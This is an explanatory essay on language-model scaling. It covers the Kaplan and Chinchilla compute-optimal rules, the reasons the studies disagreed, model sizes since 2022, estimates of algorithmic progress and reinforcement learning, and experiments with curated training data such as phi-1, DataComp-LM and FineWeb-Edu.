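L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the unavoidable part of the loss. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. For a compute budget of 6 × N × D operations, the value of N that gives the lowest loss grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, that power is one half, and N and D should grow at the same rate.

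The three methods gave powers of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At 0.50, ten times the compute requires a model 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of text to model size then stays the same at every budget, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

The two rules diverge more as compute budgets grow. Suppose a company had 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. Scaling up GPT-3 by the 2020 rule would give a model with 27 trillion parameters, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 1.6 trillion parameters and need 32 trillion tokens, more than three times what Jones thought somebody could gather.

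### Why the studies disagreed

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the division of compute between model size and data as the core of scaling laws. Kaplan's team got the general shape of the curves right but this division wrong, and later researchers have traced the error to several technical choices.

One was how they counted parameters. Every language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out because the curves looked cleaner without it. The table accounts for less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters, but it can be most of a tiny network. For example, a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. A network with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 85 million outside and 39 million inside. The second network is 18 times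 as large as the first if the table is counted, and 216 times as large if it is left out.

If the best amount of text grows in step with the full count, as DeepMind found, text grows 18-fold and compute, counted in Kaplan's way, grows about 3,900-fold. Plotting the smaller count against this compute would suggest that the best size grows as compute to the power of 0.65, when the true power is 0.50. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated DeepMind's study with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's small scale, and got a power close to 0.73. They attribute much of the disagreement to these two choices.

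Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the 2020 study on two datasets in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and identified three causes of the discrepancy. Kaplan's team had ignored the computation in the network's last layer, which is a considerable share of the total in a small model. They had not adjusted the optimizer, which updates the parameters, for each model size. They had also given every model the same warm-up, an initial period of deliberately small updates that lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after a billion tokens, before that warm-up ended.

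Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the 2020 rule failed because of when Kaplan's team measured the loss. Developers normally shrink the updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan's team had planned most runs for about 130 billion tokens and judged shorter training by losses from partway through, before the updates had fully shrunk, so shorter training looked worse than it was. Porian's team found that this made little difference. Hoffmann's team was therefore probably wrong about the cause, but both later studies confirmed its own rule.

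### The test against Gopher

DeepMind tested its rule against Gopher, its own 280-billion-parameter model. The three methods gave an estimated best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. The team then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

On the MMLU exam, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4, with Chinchilla doing worse on four.

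The comparison is fairer than most because the two models shared an architecture and were trained on text from the same collection. But Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the vocabulary and the mix of sources, and they had only these two runs at large scale. Chinchilla's training data may also have included more of the test material, since it was trained on over four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to its results on exams and reasoning tasks, where this overlap was less of a concern, than to its lower loss.

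Chinchilla's score on TruthfulQA complicates the finding that larger models repeat popular myths more often. Without examples in the prompt, it answered 43.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 29.5 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but predicted human writing better because it was trained on more text, and it was also more truthful.

Chinchilla's writing was no less offensive than Gopher's. The team generated 25,000 samples from each model and used software to rate their toxicity from 0 to 1. Gopher averaged 0.081 and Chinchilla 0.087, a negligible difference. Goldberg had expected a smaller model trained on the same data to be just as offensive.

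### How oversized the models were

GPT-3's compute provides a simple example. Training took 3.15 × 10^23 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the six-operations rule becomes

3.15 × 10^23 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N is about 51 billion, and the model would need about 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI therefore made GPT-3 more than three times too large for its budget. A network of GPT-3's actual size would have needed about 4 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal, and 12 to 14 times the compute.

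Megatron-Turing NLG was further from the best balance of size and data, with about half a training token per parameter. Its compute would have been better used to train a model of 85 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia would have needed about 40 times as much text to justify a model of its size. Chinchilla was less than a seventh of the size and used about a third less compute, yet it matched or slightly beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared. On LAMBADA, for example, Chinchilla scored 77.4 percent and Megatron-Turing NLG scored 76.6.

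This supports part of the ethics argument. Companies had been competing to build the biggest network, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the race was producing models that performed "substantially" below what the same compute could achieve. But the remedy, training on more text, makes documentation harder. Reading Chinchilla's training text would take a person about 7,500 years, more than four times as long as reading GPT-3's. DeepMind's team acknowledged the problem. They cited Bender and colleagues on the risks of language models and warned that larger collections would contain more private information and abuse. They also guessed that extra text would help only if its quality was high.

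The result barely weakened Branwen's scaling hypothesis, which was about enlarging the network, the data and the compute together, but it did undermine Branwen's practice of using parameter counts to predict when abilities would arrive. Branwen's benchmark forecast was for a model with 10 trillion parameters. DeepMind estimated that a compute-optimal model of that size would need 216 trillion tokens and over 22,000 times Gopher's compute. GPT-4 nearly fulfilled the forecast with a fraction of the parameters.

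### Why developers went below the optimal size

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the finished model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. So once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, running it has taken as much computation as training it. For Chinchilla that point comes at 4.2 trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot can reach quickly. Beyond that point, a company can save money overall by spending more to train a smaller model.

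Kaplan's team had calculated that a model 2.7 times smaller than the compute-optimal one could reach the same loss with nearly three times the training compute. The exact figures are affected by errors in the 2020 study, but the tradeoff between model size and training compute still holds.

Meta took this approach furthest with its Llama models, which anyone can download. In the table, the token ratios for the Llama models come from Ermut's *LLM Scaling Laws*, and the sizes and training tokens of the earlier models come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The last column shows how large a model the same compute could have trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

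| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 34 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |
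| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 19 billion |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 77 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 550 billion |

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but Meta used more than twice as much compute to train it. This is a clear example of the mismatch between size and energy use that Goldberg had warned about.

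### Model sizes since 2022

Branwen quickly saw the consequences of Chinchilla, forecasting in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022 that "parameter scaling halts" and that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Among models whose sizes are public, the forecast has held up, and Llama 3.1 405B came closest to PaLM's size. Branwen also expected fully trained models of about that size but thought few people would get to try them, whereas Meta released Llama 3.1 405B to everyone.

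The leading companies stopped publishing the sizes of their models, so outsiders have to estimate them. In December 2024 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, the first GPT-4o at about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. The newer models were more capable than GPT-4 but probably several times smaller.

Erdil based the estimates on speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output from the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, managed at most about 55. Erdil calculated how small a model would have to be to run that fast at that price on current chips. A company can also cut its price by accepting less profit, and Erdil thought the figure for GPT-4o could be wrong by a factor of two, which would still make the model much smaller than GPT-4.

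Erdil gave several reasons for the decline. Developers had switched to DeepMind's rule, and after ChatGPT, demand for running models far exceeded companies' plans. Distillation had also improved small models. Models such as o1 might write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, so each token had to be cheap and fast. Companies had also begun using other models to generate some of their training text, which let them spend more compute on training without enlarging the network.

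Most of these were one-time changes, and chips kept improving, so Erdil expected model sizes to rise again. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

There is still too little public information to settle the first forecast. The much larger GPT-4.5 fits it, though OpenAI soon withdrew that model. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, well below the estimate for GPT-4. *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), from the market research firm Omdia, reports that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before. Omdia attributes much of the slowdown to agents, which can get better results by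 using software tools. It doesn't explain in its announcement how it estimated the sizes that companies keep secret. If the figure is roughly right, there has been no large rebound.

Mixture-of-experts models make the question harder to answer because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number used for each token largely determines how much computation it takes. Kimi K2 has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a fifth as many for each token. A model could therefore have more parameters than GPT-4 and still take less computation to run.

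Training compute gives a rough limit on the number of active parameters. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which at 20 tokens per parameter would be enough to train about 900 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. If Anthropic, like Meta, uses more tokens per parameter, its models have fewer active parameters. The 20-token ratio comes from dense models and may not apply exactly to sparse ones, and the calculation does not limit the total number of parameters.

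### What happens when the text runs out

DeepMind's rule assumes that developers can always find new text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that training datasets would match the entire stock of public human-written text in 2026. At 20 tokens per parameter, a company that has 5 trillion tokens and cannot get more would build a model of 250 billion parameters and have no use for further compute.

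A model could train on the same text several times, but it then starts to memorize that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Baron's team, most of them at the research company Q Labs, showed this with 100 million tokens of text. With an earlier recipe for training on repeated text, the loss fell to 3.35 at a budget of 10^19 operations, then rose as they added compute.

They increased weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorizing. The best strength rose with the size of the network and the number of passes through the text, whereas earlier recipes had kept it fixed. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. With both changes, the loss kept falling and was just under 3.20 at 10^20 operations, which is a 14 percent lower perplexity than the old recipe ever reached.

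On this small collection, the best size for a single network grew quickly at first and then levelled off. After that, training more networks was a better use of extra compute.

In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (November 2026) extrapolated the result to 5 trillion tokens. At 10^29 operations, their formula calls for an ensemble with roughly 1.75 quadrillion parameters in total, about 7,000 times as many as DeepMind's rule. By the rule of thumb in the earlier paper, the ensemble would have only three or four members, so each would have hundreds of trillions of parameters. Vegesna and colleagues find such sizes plausible because the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from only about 200 million tokens.

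The exact numbers are unreliable because the team fitted its formula to networks of at most 398 million parameters and collections of at most 400 million tokens, then extrapolated to a billion times the compute of its largest tests. The general direction has better support, because *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, an earlier study by another group, also found that the loss kept falling as the network grew on a fixed collection, provided that weight decay was about 30 times stronger than usual.

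This does not justify the size of the models of 2020 and 2021. Their builders had plenty of unused text, and DeepMind soon trained on more than four times as much as they had used. Larger networks may become worthwhile again for a company that has run out of text and has compute to spare. But it would have to run every network in the ensemble for each token it produced, and the cost of running large models was a major reason developers made them smaller after GPT-4.

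## How much of the later progress came from scale?

Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute, mostly because DeepMind had divided that compute better between model size and training data. Later developers improved their methods and also used more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress since GPT-3 came from scale.

The usual measure of better methods is algorithmic efficiency, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed result. If this compute fell sixfold a year, the same result would take one thirty-sixth as much after two years. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, two years later with 5.6 × 10^23, less than twice what GPT-3 took.

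Here, "method" includes the design of the network, the training procedure, the choice of text and everything developers do after training the model to predict the next token.

### Small models that beat GPT-3

Four months after the GPT-3 paper, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) showed that a model with about 0.1 percent of GPT-3's parameters could beat it on the SuperGLUE language tests. Schick and Schütze used the model ALBERT and turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model might put "yes" or "no" in a gap between them.

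GPT-3 and ALBERT each got 32 examples per task. GPT-3 got them only in its prompt, which was too short to hold all 32 on some tasks. Schick and Schütze used the examples to adjust ALBERT's parameters, which took several hours on a single graphics processor.

The result supports nostalgebraist's complaint that a prompt was a poor way to find out what a model could do. It is weaker evidence about the value of size, because ALBERT needed new training for every task, while GPT-3 could also translate, do arithmetic and write news articles with no new training.

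OpenAI itself produced the other well-known case in 2022 with InstructGPT. People wrote sample answers to users' requests and ranked models' answers. OpenAI then trained versions of GPT-3 to give answers that people would rank highly. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a request may be another request. The small InstructGPT model was also trained to do what the user asked, which mattered more to the raters than the extra knowledge in GPT-3, a model over a hundred times as large.

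### Dividing the gains between compute and methods

A few striking cases can't show how much better methods contributed overall. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this from 1,324 test scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team first put all the models on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

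where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The formula makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

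The team then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The team had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k across the three was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

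The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. Better methods therefore account for slightly more than half of the progress, and additional compute for the rest. By the formula, the remaining 0.25 units would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to a separate estimate of 4.1-fold for notable models.

The agreement is reassuring, but the estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall in the compute required, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrusted the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Better methods contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 capability units a year, which is anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of the total yearly gain.

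Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An earlier study led by Ho (2024) covered only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, published the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That estimate tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and includes training after pretraining.

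| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1/9 |
| Amodei's guess | Progress as of 2025 | about 4-fold | 1/16 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1/36 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9-fold (3 to 40) | 1/81 |
| MIRI | Least compute for each capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1/256 to 1/3,600 |

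A commenter objected that the top figure depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think the developers of these two models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with far less.

Even a threefold fall each year halves the compute needed about every eight months, twice as fast as Branwen had expected costs to halve.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude

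In his December 2026 post on pretraining loss, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same on social media that day, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Kaplan and McCandlish were the first two authors of the 2020 scaling-law study, so neither is a longstanding sceptic about scale.

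Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough check. According to a statement from Anthropic posted by Willison (2025), the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, so it used at most about five times GPT-4's compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, 2.22. Multiplying compute by five adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, which is less than half of the 0.62-point gain. Better methods would account for the rest.

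Anthropic did not say which methods brought the gains or how much each contributed, 自由時報 notes. The figure includes training after the next-token stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But in the same forum thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Other companies may therefore owe more of their progress to compute.

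In the same post, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his other claim because the limit of 10^26 operations applies to training a single model, and a company needs far more compute to find out how best to train it.

### What reinforcement learning added

The clearest gains from better methods rather than scale came after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way on hard problems learn to write long chains of reasoning, notice their mistakes and start again. These reasoning models learned to reject many of their own bad ideas, which nostalgebraist had thought in 2021 would require a separate critic.

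o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. That gain is about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took a more than 60-fold increase in compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI found that the faster rise in capabilities since April 2024 roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, but the rise sped up several months before the first of these models came out. The method for detecting such changes is also unreliable. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Better evidence is that a forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year,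 and that every model to set a new record after October was a reasoning model.

These gains also take compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 64 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so one problem takes about 5 × 10^17 operations. A million problems would take 5 × 10^23, more than it took to train GPT-3.

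Reasoning models produce long answers, which users pay for every time they run the model. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that the switch to these models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a much higher running cost. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency that count only training compute leave out the running cost, so they make progress look cheaper than it was.

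Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, rejected the idea that scaling had hit a wall. In a December 2024 passage quoted by Willison (2024), he conceded that larger models were bringing smaller improvements on hard benchmarks. But he argued that methods like those behind o3 let scaling continue, if one also counts the compute a model uses after training.

This is a looser idea of scaling than Branwen's strong hypothesis, under which larger networks trained on more data would be enough. Researchers had to find out how to train a model to reason, as his weak hypothesis predicts. But reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that a model already gives sometimes, so it works best on a model that has learned a great deal from text.

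### Do better methods depend on scale?

Defenders of scale can reply that many of the better methods would have been little use without large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found considerable support for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

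The researchers began with small networks, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, those tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Including other studies' estimates for untested improvements still left the total factor below 100.

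The team found much of the missing gain when it compared networks of different sizes. Before the transformer, the standard design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

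DeepMind's rule for dividing compute has the same property, because the 2020 rule goes further wrong as budgets grow. The team extended its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer trained by the 2020 rule | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 rule to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements worth the same at any scale | 2.6-fold |
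| All together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from new methods than those with small budgets. They also warn that a method may look unimpressive in a small experiment and prove useful only in a large one.

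The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The team's own networks had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably. Their total differs from the older estimate by a factor of 6.5, which remains unexplained. The study covers work only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

If the pattern holds, nobody can divide progress neatly between compute and methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. Doubling both raises capability to 400. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that a better method saves the same proportion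 of compute at every scale, and acknowledged having too little data to test this.

The same economics paper offers another explanation, which is less favourable to scale. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their companies were building large models. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that need little compute, and perhaps found some, though the historical record can't show whether they would have. The ethics group argued in 2021 that the race to build larger models was displacing research into such methods.

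Recent progress may also depend less on scale than the long-term figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes this argument with invented numbers. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations in 2025 and three times as many in 2026, and that its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The measured efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. Testing the new methods at the 2025 scale might show a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is small because compute grows far less in a year than it did between the LSTM and GPT-4. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their progress and has asked them to publish the figures.

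Developers also need compute to find new methods, since researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). Much of that spending goes to serving customers, so the total is a poor measure of research spending. Still, the increase shows how much a company's use of compute can grow while most of its training runs stay below 10^26 operations.

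AI models now do part of the research as well. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. To the extent that scale made Claude capable of this work, scale also contributed to the methods Claude helps find.

METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. Quadrupling labour alone would roughly double the rate, while quadrupling both would quadruple it. Once Tadepalli counts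 the additional compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

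## Can carefully chosen data make a small model match a large one?

Choosing training text more carefully, which developers call curation, is one of the better methods they found after GPT-3. The ethics group had also recommended curation in 2021, but for a different purpose.

### Two meanings of curation

Bender and colleagues asked developers to build datasets through "a thoughtful process of deciding what to put in". They cited archives as an example of the effort this deserves. They also cited movements in education that had turned to oral history because colonial views dominate the written record. They wanted someone to know what is in the text and be accountable for it.

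Developers who advertise curated data today usually mean text that a program has filtered, or that another language model has written, to raise test scores, without anyone having to read it. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024) reports that machine learning researchers struggle to apply the standard principles of data curation, partly because the two fields use the same terms to mean different things.

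The two aims can conflict. OpenAI had already filtered GPT-3's web text with a program that selected pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Bender's group objected that nobody had measured what else the filter removed. Google's C4 collection drops every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex. This removes pornography, but also pages where LGBTQ people write about their own lives.

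The experiments below test whether carefully chosen text raises a model's scores, and whether it raises them enough for a small model to match a large one. They don't test whether documentation makes developers more accountable, since a company can get excellent scores from a dataset it keeps secret.

### Microsoft's textbook experiment

Much of the Python code on the web is hard to learn from because it depends on missing files or only sets constants and arranges buttons. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) guessed that a model would learn faster from code that resembled a good textbook.

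The Microsoft Research team had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their value to a beginner. They then trained a simple classifier to imitate the ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens from 35 billion tokens of code. They also had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

The cleanest test used networks of 350 million parameters and HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A network trained on the unfiltered code never scored above 12.2 percent, even after about 200 billion tokens. One trained on the filtered code reached 17.7 percent after about 75 billion tokens. Adding the textbooks to the training data raised the score to 20.1 percent.

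The full model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters. Before training on the exercises, it scored 29 percent, about the same as CodeGen, a model with twelve times as many parameters. Training on the exercises raised its score to 50.6 percent. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6 percent. By the six-operations rule, training phi-1 took about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than 0.5 percent of StarCoder's total, not counting the computation used by the larger models that prepared its data.

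The 29 percent score is safer evidence than the jump to 50.6 percent, because the exercises, like HumanEval, involve writing a short Python function that fits a description. The team checked that the exercises did not include problems similar to the test's, but practice in the right format helps even when every question is new.

Size still mattered, too. A 350-million-parameter model that went through the same training, exercises included, scored 45 percent.

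Phi-1's training text was small enough to document thoroughly, which came close to what the ethics group wanted. It had about 7 billion tokens, which a person could read in roughly 37 years without a break, compared with 1,600 years for GPT-3's, so a large team could get through it. Gunasekar and colleagues even cite the ethics paper when they argue that smaller models reduce environmental impact. But they left out some details of how they generated the text, "for proprietary reasons", so outsiders could not find out exactly how Microsoft had made the dataset.

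### Changing nothing but the data

Competing models differ in design, training procedure and compute as well as training text, so comparing them is a poor way to judge the data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest to isolate the data's effect. They published 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and contestants choose which to keep. The organisers fix the network, the training program and the number of training tokens, then run 53 tests on the finished model.

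They also ran 416 experiments of their own. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the details of the filter moved the score on the MMLU exam from 35 to 44 percent. Random guessing scores 25 percent, so the best filter nearly doubled the margin over guessing.

The best-performing filter was a simple program based on single words and pairs of words, trained on well-chosen examples of good and bad text. Human judgements of quality were of little use for picking training text, which suggests that careful selection by people may not produce the best scores.

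Datasets that did well with small models mostly did well with larger ones. Results from models of about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion parameters, and for models of 2.8 billion the correlation was 0.98. The smallest experiment takes 26 hours on a single high-end processor, so a university with little money can do useful research on data without training a large model.

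The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of its best text. The model scored 64 percent on MMLU. The slightly larger Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. Better text therefore saved a great deal of computation, but the two models are about the same size, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model can match a large one.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value to school pupils, a criterion chosen to avoid favouring highly technical pages. The team used a small program trained to predict these ratings to cut a collection of 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, called FineWeb-Edu. They then trained identical networks of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Filtering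 raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent, and the score on ARC, a test of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent.

Intuition about data quality can be badly wrong. Penedo and colleagues had first removed duplicate pages across all 96 of the archive's snapshots, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest ones. A model trained on what remained of a 2013 snapshot did worse than one trained on the deleted part. The remaining pages held more advertisements and lists of keywords, and had apparently survived because nobody had copied them.

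The measured "quality" of a dataset also depends on the test. MMLU and ARC are exams, and a filter that looks for school material finds text that resembles exams. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or Li's collection. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and another science test, while those trained on Li's text, which is more varied and conversational, did better on two tests of common sense. SmolLM2's developers mixed the two, using 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% Li's text.

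Further filtering of this kind may be yielding smaller gains. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) compares a newer educational filter with FineWeb-Edu, keeping the mathematics and code in the mixture unchanged. The improvements on the MMLU family of tests were close to zero.

### Phi-3-mini and the 60 percent mark

None of these experiments sets a small model against a large one. Microsoft's later Phi models do, though with less control over everything else.

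Phi-1.5 extended the textbook method from code to general language. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), it did about as well as Llama 2 7B on nearly all the benchmarks. The developers also trained a version only on filtered web pages, using 15 percent of a collection called Falcon. This version beat a model of similar size trained on the entire collection. Phi-2 followed in December 2023 with 2.7 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini in April 2024 with 3.8 billion.

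Phi-3-mini scored 68.8 percent on MMLU in Microsoft's tests, compared with 71.4 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for both models on 22 tests. Phi-3-mini scored higher on seven and was less than five points behind on another nine. After the developers stored its parameters less precisely, it fitted into 1.8 gigabytes and ran on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection, at more than 12 tokens a second.

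Stanford University's AI Index made the model famous with a comparison that Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) repeats. The smallest model to pass 60 percent on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction.

The 2022 figure is wrong because it leaves out DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had scored 67.6 percent that March with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold, which is still large.

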